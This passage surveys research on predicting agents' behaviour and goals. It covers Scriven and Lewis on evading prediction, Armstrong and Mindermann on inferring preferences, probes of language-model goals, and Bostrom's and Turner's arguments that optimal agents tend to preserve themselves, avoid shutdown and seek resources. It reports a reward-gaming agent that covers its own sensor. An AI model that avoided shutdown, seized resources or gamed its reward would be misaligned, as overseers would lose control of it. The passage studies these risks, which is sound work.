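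People disagree about how much these results imply for AI. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that Turing's result and several others prove that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude more cautiously in *Impossibility Results in AI* that such theorems rule out complete guarantees of security. Fox doubts that Rice's theorem settles, in general, whether we can decide if an arbitrary machine is contained or moral. CSER's point counts against the stronger readings. The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, and anyone who wants a guarantee about one AI system has to examine that system to find out whether a proof is possible.

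### Processes with no shortcut

A formula can give the balance of a fixed-interest savings account after 50 years without anyone working through each year. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such formula. Learning what that process will do at its millionth step takes about as much work as running it for a million steps.

His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black or white cells that all update together at each step. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Starting from one black cell in a white row, the middle cell is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no obvious pattern as it continues. The rule is simple, but knowing it does not by itself reveal the colour of the middle cell at the millionth step.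 Wolfram conjectured that there is no shortcut to working this out, and in 2019 he offered prize money for settling this and related questions.

Irreducibility differs from the halting problem because anyone can find the result of the millionth step by computing the steps before it. If a predictor's computer is ten times as fast as the agent's, and she knows what the agent will encounter, she can find that result in a tenth of the time the agent takes. She loses this advantage if the agent already runs on the fastest hardware available, or if she would also have to simulate its surroundings.

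The broad features of a system's behaviour can be predictable even when the details can only be found by running it. In Rule 30, a cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step, so we know without a simulation that after a million steps, every cell more than a million places from the starting black cell will still be white. Similarly, there may be no way to predict a chess program's moves without running its search, but a weak opponent can still be sure of losing to it.

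Surprise alone is poor evidence that a system's behaviour is irreducible, because people are often surprised by things they could have worked out. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect.

### An agent that defies the forecast

A forecast can also fail because its subject finds out about it. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), begins with examples of public forecasts, such as an insurer's refusal to cover a bad driver. The refusal reveals that the insurer expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. A predictor can avoid this by keeping her forecast secret, but Scriven argues that secrecy does not help against some people.

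He described a person who wants above all to do something the predictor has not foreseen. Suppose that, if predicted, this person's best option is worth 5 to him and his worst is worth 3. If surprising the predictor is worth more than 2, he will prefer any unpredicted option to any predicted one. Scriven also assumes that he chooses rationally, knows everything the predictor knows about him, and can work out what follows from it before he has to act. The argument is then short:

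1. Suppose the predictor's information implies, correctly, that he will choose a particular option.
2. He has the same information, so he can work out that the predictor expects this choice.
3. He therefore chooses something else, and the forecast is false, contrary to the supposition.

So the predictor's information must imply either a false forecast or none at all. Scriven noted that a programmer could easily build a computer to defy forecasts in the same way. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes an even simpler device, which receives a forecast of whether it will light its red or green lamp and then lights the other. Dorst remarks that the contrarian program in Turing's proof has the same construction. Someone outside the universe could still predict the lamp correctly, because her forecast would never reach the device.

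If there are only two options, a third party who knows the forecast can predict such a person's choice, since he always does the opposite of what the forecaster expects. Scriven replies that the person may want to surprise the third party as well. But he cannot surprise everyone, because if one observer writes down "left" and another "right", one of them will be correct. With a hundred options, the third party can conclude only that he will not take the one the forecaster named, which leaves 99. Scriven accepts that such vague forecasts are safe, and that people become surer of a forecast as they make it less specific.

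In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can both have enough time to finish their calculations. They called this the Compatibility Premise. The predictor needs enough time because otherwise her failure shows only that she ran out of it. The person avoiding prediction needs enough time to reproduce her calculation, or he cannot know what to avoid, but each calculation must take account of the other.

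They granted that for any given avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and that for any given predictor there could be an avoider with enough to evade her. It does not follow that both can have enough against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other. If neither side has a shortcut, and each must do all of the other's calculation plus a little more, they cannot both finish. The predictor's forecast is correct if only she finishes, but she is left guessing if only the avoider does.

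Lewis and Richardson agreed that nobody could predict an avoider who refuses to choose until he has finished calculating. But if the predictor may also wait as long as she likes, both will calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their answer seems right against Scriven's claim of unpredictability in principle. In practice, it means the side with more computing power or time will usually prevail, which favours an abler agent if it wants to avoid prediction. The answer also helps only a predictor who keeps her forecast secret. An agent that hears the forecast can defy it without calculating anything, as even Dorst's lamp can. Scriven added that acting on a secret forecast may reveal it, so a predictor with good private information should save it for when much is at stake.

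None of this applies to an agent that doesn't care whether it is predicted. For example, a woman driving a friend to the airport won't turn back just because her friend expects to get there.

### Players who predict each other

In some games, both players have a reason to avoid being predicted. In matching pennies, A and B each place a penny heads or tails up at the same moment. If the pennies match, B pays A a dollar, and if they differ, A pays B a dollar. If A expects B to play tails, he will plan to play tails too. If B foresees this, she will play heads. If A foresees that, he will switch to heads, and if B foresees the switch, she will go back to tails. Whatever definite choices the two make, one of them would want to switch on learning the other's.

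In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal odds, and neither would gain by being the only one to change strategy. Each can then predict the other's probabilities perfectly, but not which side of the penny the other will show next.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked what happens when players do not know each other's tastes. In their example, two people play a game with pennies every day, and the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize, and they learn about each other only by watching the pennies.

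A strictly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her. With one-dollar stakes, player B is indifferent only when she thinks the chance of A playing heads is exactly 50%. If winning with tails against heads is worth $1.10 to her, and everything else is still worth a dollar, the balance point moves to 48.8%, so at 49% she should play tails every time. Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the play so far, while the balance point depends on her tastes, which could fall anywhere in a continuous range. The probability that her forecast exactly equals the balance point is therefore zero.

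In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care only about the current round will always make a definite choice. To forecast well, each must give a high probability to what the other will actually do. If both did, each would choose the best reply to the other's actual choice, which is impossible because one of them always loses and would have done better by switching. So in every round, at least one player's forecast must be badly wrong.

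Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player games in which the players' interests are almost exactly opposed and every equilibrium gives each action some chance. Whatever rule the players use to learn from past play, with probability one at least one player's average forecasting error does not shrink to zero. To see why, suppose both forecast well over a long stretch. Neither can expect to win much, because one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and a player who expected to lose could switch to tossing a coin. A player who nearly always chose the same side would let the other win easily, so both must be choosing at random. That again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero.

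According to the published abstract, the forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". The authors' own version has "in almost every time period" instead. The published wording is more cautious and fits the theorem better, because forecasts can be good for long runs and still have an average error above zero.

Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may find regularities that the players cannot use. In matching pennies, for example, each player might assume that the other will keep playing heads as often as in the past, and choose the best reply. The long-run share of heads then settles at its equilibrium value, so an observer could forecast it even though the players go on mispredicting each other.

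Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had earlier proved that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others are using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet in games like matching pennies. A player may begin by believing that her opponent tosses a biased coin each round, when in fact the opponent is choosing heads or tails deliberately. Foster and Young's players see only each other's actions, so their theorem does not apply to a predictor who can read the other player's program.

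Mehmet Ismail, of King's College London, allows the human player to read the machine's program. This can help in matching pennies. If the program plays heads 60% of the time, a human who wants to match it can play heads every time and win 20 cents a round on average. But if the program chooses heads or tails with equal odds, even a human who has read every line of it cannot expect to come out ahead.

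*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) therefore uses the centipede game, in which random choice offers less protection. Two players take turns to stop or continue. The total prize grows each time someone continues, but whoever stops gets the better share. A rational player would stop on the last turn, so the other should stop on the turn before, and so on back to the start. In experiments with long games, people mostly continue for some time and earn more than they would by stopping at once.

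Ismail calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms the human in at least one game, never does worse than the human in any game, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. His revised version, *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, gives the four assumptions as the existence of such a machine, a human whose strategy it cannot predict, the human's access to the machine's strategy, and the human's rationality. The proof shows that they cannot all be true:

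1. If the machine nearly always stops at once, it earns less than ordinary people do, so experts would judge its play below average. It must therefore continue at the start with a probability of at least a quarter.
2. The human reads the machine's strategy and chooses the best reply. If the program would stop on its fifth turn, for example, she stops just before it does.
3. The machine cannot predict her strategy, so it cannot make the best reply to her in turn.
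4. Over repeated games in which they swap roles, she earns more than the machine. It is therefore not superhuman.

Dropping any one of the assumptions removes the contradiction. Without access to the program, the human may guess wrongly. If she is irrational, she may fail to use what she learns. If the machine can model her brain, it may outguess her instead. Ismail concludes that governments should restrict machines' access to data about people's minds and give selected researchers access to the machines.

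The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "superhuman". A machine could be far better than people at nearly everything and still fail the definition by losing one game to somebody who had read its program, much as KataGo lost to opponents trained against a copy of it. Ismail also sets no limit on how much the human can calculate, although Lewis and Richardson insisted on such a limit. The human must work out the best reply to the machine's program during the game, and in a game as large as chess that might take a computer as powerful as the machine.

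## Inferring an unfamiliar mind's goals from what it does

A poker player called Alice holds two kings. The five cards she shares with her opponent, Bob, include another king and two tens, so he can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. If she wants money, she has presumably worked out from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. But she may instead be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call is perfectly rational under both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite goals in this hand.

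*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice playing poker with Bob. An observer who can't see how Alice decides has to infer what she wants, what she believes and how well she reasons, all from the same actions. Different combinations of the three can produce those actions. Watching more hands would help, especially one in which Alice knew Bob's cards, but only if the observer assumes that she wants the same thing each time and isn't bad at poker.

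### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language met a similar problem. Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a translator who faces a completely unknown language and can observe only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine claimed that no translation made this way could be uniquely correct. His student Donald Davidson asked what such an interpreter has to assume. She needs some idea of what a speaker believes to tell what his sentences mean, but she can't easily find out what he believes until she understands them.

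Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, the assumption that the speaker is largely rational and that most of his beliefs are true. Lander University's account divides it into two parts, the principles of coherence and correspondence. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought (coherence) and takes him to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place (correspondence). Davidson later called "charity" a misnomer because he thought the assumption was necessary for interpreting anyone, not a kindness to the speaker.

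In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a rival, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should take the connections between a speaker's beliefs, his desires and the world to be as similar to her own as possible. The two principles can give different answers when somebody makes a natural mistake. Suppose Bob really has the tens. An interpreter trying to credit Alice with as many true beliefs as possible would conclude that she knew this and meant to lose. On Grandy's principle, Alice more likely wanted the money and made the mistake that most people would make with such a good hand. Davidson himself sought the best agreement rather than the most, so his version of charity can probably allow for her mistake too.

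Humanity is the harder principle to justify for a mind unlike ours. It works between people because they have similar brains and needs, but applying it to an alien assumes a similarity that is in doubt. Correspondence has a milder form of this problem, because an interpreter can use instruments to discover and correct for differences in perception, such as a bat's response to echoes that people can't hear. Coherence is the hardest assumption to give up, because ascribing beliefs to a creature would predict nothing if those beliefs had no logical connection with one another or with its acts. This is a good reason to try assuming coherence, but it isn't evidence that a particular creature is coherent.

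Even when charity is justified, it doesn't settle what a creature wants, because any act is rational for a creature whose only wish is to perform that act.

### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe an agent by its policy, reward function and planner. The policy, π, lists what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how much the agent wants it. The planner, p, converts the reward function into the policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly can learn nothing more by watching the agent. She still has to find the right planner and reward function among all the pairs for which p(R) = π.

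Suppose explorers find a creature living beside a pool. It bathes whenever the water is warm and stays out whenever the water is cold. At least three readings fit:

| Reading | Bathe when warm | Stay out when warm | Bathe when cold | Stay out when cold | How the creature chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
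| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit and ignores reward |

On the first reading, the creature likes warm baths and gets them. On the second, it hates them but always does what it hates. On the third, it wants nothing. The third reading also proves the theorem. Its planner ignores the reward function, so replacing the zero rewards with any other numbers leaves the behaviour unchanged. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every policy.

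All three readings make identical predictions for every situation on the list, so someone who only wants to know what the creature will do tomorrow doesn't need to choose between them. But a visitor who wants to help the creature does have to choose. On the first reading, she should leave it alone; on the second, she should fence off the pool whenever the water is warm; and on the third, she needn't do anything for it. She also has no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever she does, some reward function makes her loss at least half the worst possible loss.

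The readings also lead to different predictions if the creature becomes better at getting what it wants. A rational bather will go on bathing in warm water, whereas an anti-rational one that learned to choose well would start avoiding it. Anyone using an agent's behaviour to predict what a more capable version would do therefore has to separate the agent's goals from its errors.

Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to prefer any one of the three readings in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation, meaning a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That program needs only a short addition to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. All three readings are close to this limit, because each can be built from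 the policy by adding a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does". Reversing the sign of the reward in any explanation, and having the planner reverse it back, also adds only a short instruction, so a goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it has to record which of the agent's habits are biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of people's behaviour would include this effect, but it would not classify it as a bias, or paying more for better chocolate as rational.

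A critic replied that the same argument would work against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could always "explain" the history of the universe by starting from an empty void and adding a law that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature. The critic added that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour, however complicated, might be the simplest way to generate it, and that the paper does not rule this out.

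This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but as Armstrong pointed out in reply, it weakens the argument about opposite goals less. A strict simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra binary digit in its program, so an explanation just five digits shorter would be favoured 32 to 1. But in the pool example, which explanation is shorter depends on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the highest number or the lowest, and that is not evidence about the creature.

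People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are acting foolishly. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. The principles of charity and humanity are attempts to state some of them. Charity, for example, rules out the anti-rational bather, but an observer has to assume it because the bather's behaviour can't establish it.

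### An alien who misreads people

Armstrong later told a story about an observer with different assumptions. An alien studying humans notices that people say different things in public and in private, and when excited and when calm. In her own species, what people say in public under strong emotion is what they really mean. She assumes humans are the same, and finds plenty of evidence. People praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then go out of their way to serve them. Their behaviour matches the public praise, so she takes the mockery for a kind of social bonding.

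Explaining the mistake calmly to the alien only produces more of the speech she ignores. She may agree politely, since she believes humans expect this in such conversations. If people try shouting the correction in public, others will shout the opposite, and the shouting will seem forced. She then adds a rule that public outbursts are not authentic when they express conclusions reached in private. The rule is true, but it makes her misunderstanding harder to correct.

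Armstrong distinguishes the strong claim that such an observer could never learn the human theory of mind, even with unlimited time, from the weak claim that she could not learn it in a reasonable time. The story supports only the weak claim, and he says he is unsure whether the problem is solvable. Several readers thought the problem was easier than he made it look.

One proposed test is for the alien to find a fact that people have reason to lie about and check whether their public or private statements about it are more often true. This seems a good way to learn when people are honest about facts, and it might well give her reason to doubt her theory. But it is less useful for learning what people want, because there is no separate record of their wishes to check the statements against.

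Another reader suggested ignoring what aliens say and instead trying to trade with them, or watching how they spend energy, since energy is always scarce. Armstrong answered that an observer who did this with people might conclude that they don't want to be rich, because they ignore profitable opportunities that the observer can see. The reader replied that people may not have noticed those opportunities, just as ants that like sugar may not know about a spill on a kitchen counter miles away. This is a sensible correction, but it requires the observer to distinguish not knowing about an opportunity from not caring about it or being unable to plan for it.

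A third person was surprised that the alien was so confident. Armstrong replied that by this stage she might predict human behaviour better than people do, so her record would give her little reason to doubt herself. An observer can therefore accurately predict what people do and still be wrong about what they want. Humans also disagree about which behaviour shows their real values, so it is understandable that the alien finds this difficult. Someone questioned whether calm private speech is closer to those values, since some people use excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back.

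### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Even an observer who knows that an agent is rational and what it is trying to achieve may be unable to predict what it will do in unfamiliar surroundings, because she doesn't know what it believes about them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much she can infer.

They assume that the agent acts on a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the action that is best according to that model. They claim only that such a model describes an AI system's behaviour, not that the system literally contains one. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each action are correct in the environment where it was observed.

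The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the patients it has seen, A cures 40% and B cures 60%. Two in five of these patients have a particular level of blood pressure, and at that level A cures half and B cures all. Doctors now want to use the system for patients taking a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. Which treatment will it choose?

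The other three-fifths of patients never had this blood pressure in the data. The system might believe that all of them would recover at this blood pressure, or that none would, under either treatment. It could therefore expect B to cure between 40% and 100% of patients, and A between 20% and 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything the system has seen. In one, the system expects B to cure 80% of the new patients and A 20%, so it chooses B. In the other, it expects B to cure 40% and A 80%, so it chooses A.

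Their first theorem gives an exact test for this kind of known change. The observer can rule out an action if some alternative is better even when she makes the least favourable assumptions about the alternative and the most favourable ones about the action. Here she can't rule out A, because B's worst case is 40 percentage points below A's best case. She could have ruled it out if more than two-thirds of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them. When the test fails, there are always two world models that fit the data but lead to different choices, so better analysis of the same data wouldn't help. Observing the system in several environments can tighten the limits further.

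If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the data. If both know how common each level of blood pressure is in the new population, she may be able to rule out some actions. Bellot and colleagues' formula for that case is not exact, so a system may be more predictable than the formula indicates.

They also ask what behaviour reveals about how the system views its own decisions. They call a decision fair if the system believes that the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as the other sex. An observer can learn essentially nothing about this belief from behaviour, but she can learn a little more about the system's beliefs about harm. B harms a patient if he would have recovered with A but does not recover with B. Since A cures only 40% of patients, the system cannot believe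 that B harms more than 40%.

The limits get looser as the assumptions become more realistic. If the system's beliefs can be wrong by up to ten percentage points, B's worst case is 55 points below A's best case, rather than 40. If the system pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured one, and at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the measure also count as healthy by the system's idea, the guaranteed limit is 64 points. If nothing is known about how the two ideas are related, the limit is 100 points, the worst possible, and the observer can learn nothing about the choice from behaviour, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

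All these limits come from counting every world model that fits the data, however strange. An observer with good reasons to think some of these models are unlikely can make a much more confident forecast, but those reasons have to come from something other than the behaviour.

### Origins, experiments and internal workings

An agent's origin can provide such reasons. Natural selection favours creatures that survive, and developers train AI systems on a score they have chosen. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals are certainly not evolution's goals, and Bellot and colleagues allow for a trained system that pursues something correlated with its score. Selection and training also act on goals only through behaviour, so a creature that wanted to die but always failed would survive as well as one that wanted to live. Knowing an agent's origin makes some goals much more plausible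 than others, provided the observer already assumes the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a proof that an experimenter who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal. The proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, that everything relevant is observable, and that the agent's behaviour carries over perfectly to new environments. The researchers think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

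Their own experiment shows why. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The model may slightly want keys, or it may want only to reach the goal and wrongly expect the key to help, and its route through the maze fits both explanations.

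Armstrong and Mindermann write out two programs for Alice in the poker example. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Anyone reading the programs could tell which Alice wanted money, but only because the variables have names like "cards" and "behaviour", and only if those names are accurate. Some readers of the alien story argued that a perfect simulation of a brain must contain its owner's preferences, since the owner knows them. Armstrong agreed that access to the brain would make the preferences easier to infer, but said someone would still have to label its parts, for example by identifying a pleasure centre.

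Researchers try to supply such labels for neural networks by training probes, which are functions that predict something a person can understand, such as a position on a map, from a network's internal activity. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives two safeguards. The first is to keep the probe simple, because a complex one could compute the answer itself instead of finding what the network has computed. The second is to alter the activity and see whether the output changes, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

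Probing can fail completely. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could not tell which task each network had learned. The paper's explanation is that so many different networks can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. The test was hard, though, because the classifier saw only the raw weights, not what the networks did with an input.

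Probes of a network's activity while it works have done better. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the maze from inside GPT-OSS-20B, showing the approximate positions of the model and the goal. They also recovered plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. An observer needs this kind of evidence to distinguish a strange goal from a mistaken belief, because a move that looks foolish on the real map may be sensible on the model's own.

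Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, came closer to reading a goal directly. They gave a 32-billion-parameter language model a list of small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They then examined the output of 122 of its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current point. They could obtain a correct description of the next task from this output more than 90% of the time, three tokens (roughly, word fragments) before the model began the code for it. Another language model judged the descriptions, giving credit for partial matches. When the researchers copied the same output into a run in a different programming language, the model usually carried out the original task in the new language. The output therefore affects what the model does, and represents the task rather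 than particular words.

This is strong evidence about the next step of a task, but the prompt had already listed the steps. The method was much less reliable when the model had to work out the task from examples. Across 39 such tasks, the description was right 36% of the time on average. It was right over 80% of the time for some tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, but under 20% of the time for translation into Spanish or German. None of these results shows what a model would pursue if nobody had given it a task.

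Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that the model does not seem to maintain a goal while it works. It repeatedly returns to the instructions, compares them with what it has written so far, and determines what remains. When they changed what a larger group of 250 heads read from the instructions just before the model started a task, it switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. Whether such a state counts as a goal depends on whether goals must persist continuously, which philosophers dispute. These findings mean that a goal read from inside such a model at one moment is a reliable guide to its later behaviour only while the text it is working from continues to support that goal.

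## What can be foretold without knowing the mind in detail

A forecast about an agent that does not exist yet, or one on a planet that no one has visited, has to rest on something other than observations of its behaviour or internal workings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggested three starting points for predicting a superintelligence: the goal its designers mean to give it, the motives it inherits from a human original, and the means that would be useful to it whatever it wants. A fourth is the limits that physics, scarce resources and competition place on any agent.

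### What the builders know

Designers who can give an agent a lasting goal can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a more intelligent agent will do so more resourcefully. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, knew the criterion by which it chose its moves. Bostrom points out that outsiders can also make this kind of prediction before the agent exists, if they know who will build it and what those people will want from it.

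The designer may be an AI system writing its own replacement. By Vinge's principle, it cannot check a smarter successor by examining each action the successor will take. It has to reason about those actions in general terms, for example by establishing that the successor will take only actions that the successor has found to serve the goal. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this Vingean reflection.

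They found it surprisingly hard to make exact. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It might argue as follows:

1. The successor will perform an action only after proving that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

An agent cannot prove that its successor's proofs of safety are correct if both use the same system of proof. By Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system able to do arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which it cannot do. It can vouch for a successor with a weaker system of proof, but then each generation would be able to prove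 less than the last. Human engineers avoid this problem because they don't demand proof; they trust a program because they have tested it and know how it works. A forecaster who accepts a high probability can do the same.

A more practical weakness is that the developers of a neural network know the score they trained it on, but may not know the criterion by which it chooses. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of two ways this can go wrong. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with plenty of keys. Anyone who knew how the first agent was scored could have predicted that it would score well, but probably not that it would use a bucket. For the second, even the prediction about the score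 would have been wrong.

### What a mind keeps from its human originals

Bostrom's example of inheritance is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Nobody has made one, but the person's friends could predict such a copy much as they predict the person, including by imagining themselves in its place. Bostrom warns that the copying might corrupt the person's motives, and that later enhancement might change them. Even a perfect copy would soon face choices the original never had, such as whether to make a thousand more copies of itself.

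Language models are connected to people more loosely, through the human writing that developers train them on. The case for inheritance is that this writing is full of aims and moral judgements, so a network that predicts it well must have learned a good deal about them. Thorstad argues on these grounds that advanced systems are unlikely to interpret their instructions as crudely as the tomato agent did. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It replied that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm.

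That answer is evidence that the model can work out what a decent person would say. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, because the model could represent human values accurately just to predict text, as it does with grammar. A con artist, for example, can understand his victims' values very well without sharing them. People also write about cruelty, revenge and invented villains, so a model could absorb those motives from the same books. Further training on particular tasks may then change whatever it absorbed.

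However, the argument from inheritance holds even if a model copies human values imperfectly, as long as training on human writing makes some goals much more probable than others. A model trained this way seems more likely to end up with a recognisably human aim, good or bad, than with the aim of counting grains of sand. Experiments are needed to find out how much more likely.

### Means that suit many ends

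Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent, however intelligent or unintelligent, could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. If the thesis is right, a forecaster who knows nothing about an agent's makers or ancestry cannot infer its goals from its intelligence, or assume that a very clever agent would not devote itself to something pointless.

Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. This lets him avoid a dispute about whether some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom needs to claim only that the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what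 he wants. He allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and it does not imply that the strange ones are likely. Someone who knows how a system came about may still have good reason to expect one goal over another.

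Agents with different final goals may want the same means. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. These include tendencies to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He thought the word "drive" was misleading, because people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing them helps most people get what they want.

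Bostrom gives five such means, with exceptions to each:

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | A duplicate with the same goal would do as well |
| Keeping its final goals | A later self with other goals would pursue those instead | Others will make deals only with an agent that visibly changes its goals to include keeping promises |
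| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | Reliable advice is available more cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | The technology costs more than it is worth to the agent |
| More resources | Almost any project can use matter and energy | Rivals already hold them |

The sea squirt is an exception to the rule that intelligence is valuable. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

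An agent with a modest goal may still seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less to its expected success than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected success will keep checking as long as it has nothing better to do. The example assumes that checking and gathering resources have no downside that matters to the agent. If it placed even a small value on leaving things alone, it would stop at some point.

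Bostrom expects predictions of this kind to become more reliable as agents become more intelligent, because such agents are more likely to notice what would help them achieve their goals. He does not expect the predictions to reveal an agent's specific actions. An observer might correctly predict that a superintelligence will seek energy without foreseeing that it will use a physical process people have not discovered.

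### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. It describes an agent's world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent acts to collect the greatest total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

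A small example shows the main idea. An agent must either shut down permanently or enter a room, where it chooses one of two places, A or B, and stays there. It cares only about where it ends up. Any three different rewards, such as 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutting down is best only in the two where being off has the highest reward. In the other four, the agent should enter the room.

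Power, on Turner and colleagues' definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the average, over many reward functions, of the best result that an agent can get from where it is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the greatest total reward obtainable from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now, and E stands for the average. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent entering the room can take the larger of two, which averages 2/3. A third place to settle would raise the average to 3/4.

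The general theorem compares two states, where the options open from one include a copy of the options open from the other once the states are relabelled. Any set of rewards can be rearranged among the states, and the state with more options has more power in at least as many of these rearrangements as the other state does. A related result is that moving towards the larger set of options is optimal in at least as many rearrangements as moving towards the smaller set, provided that no other first move leads to either set. Because models of an agent's world often represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, most reward functions in such models favour avoiding it.

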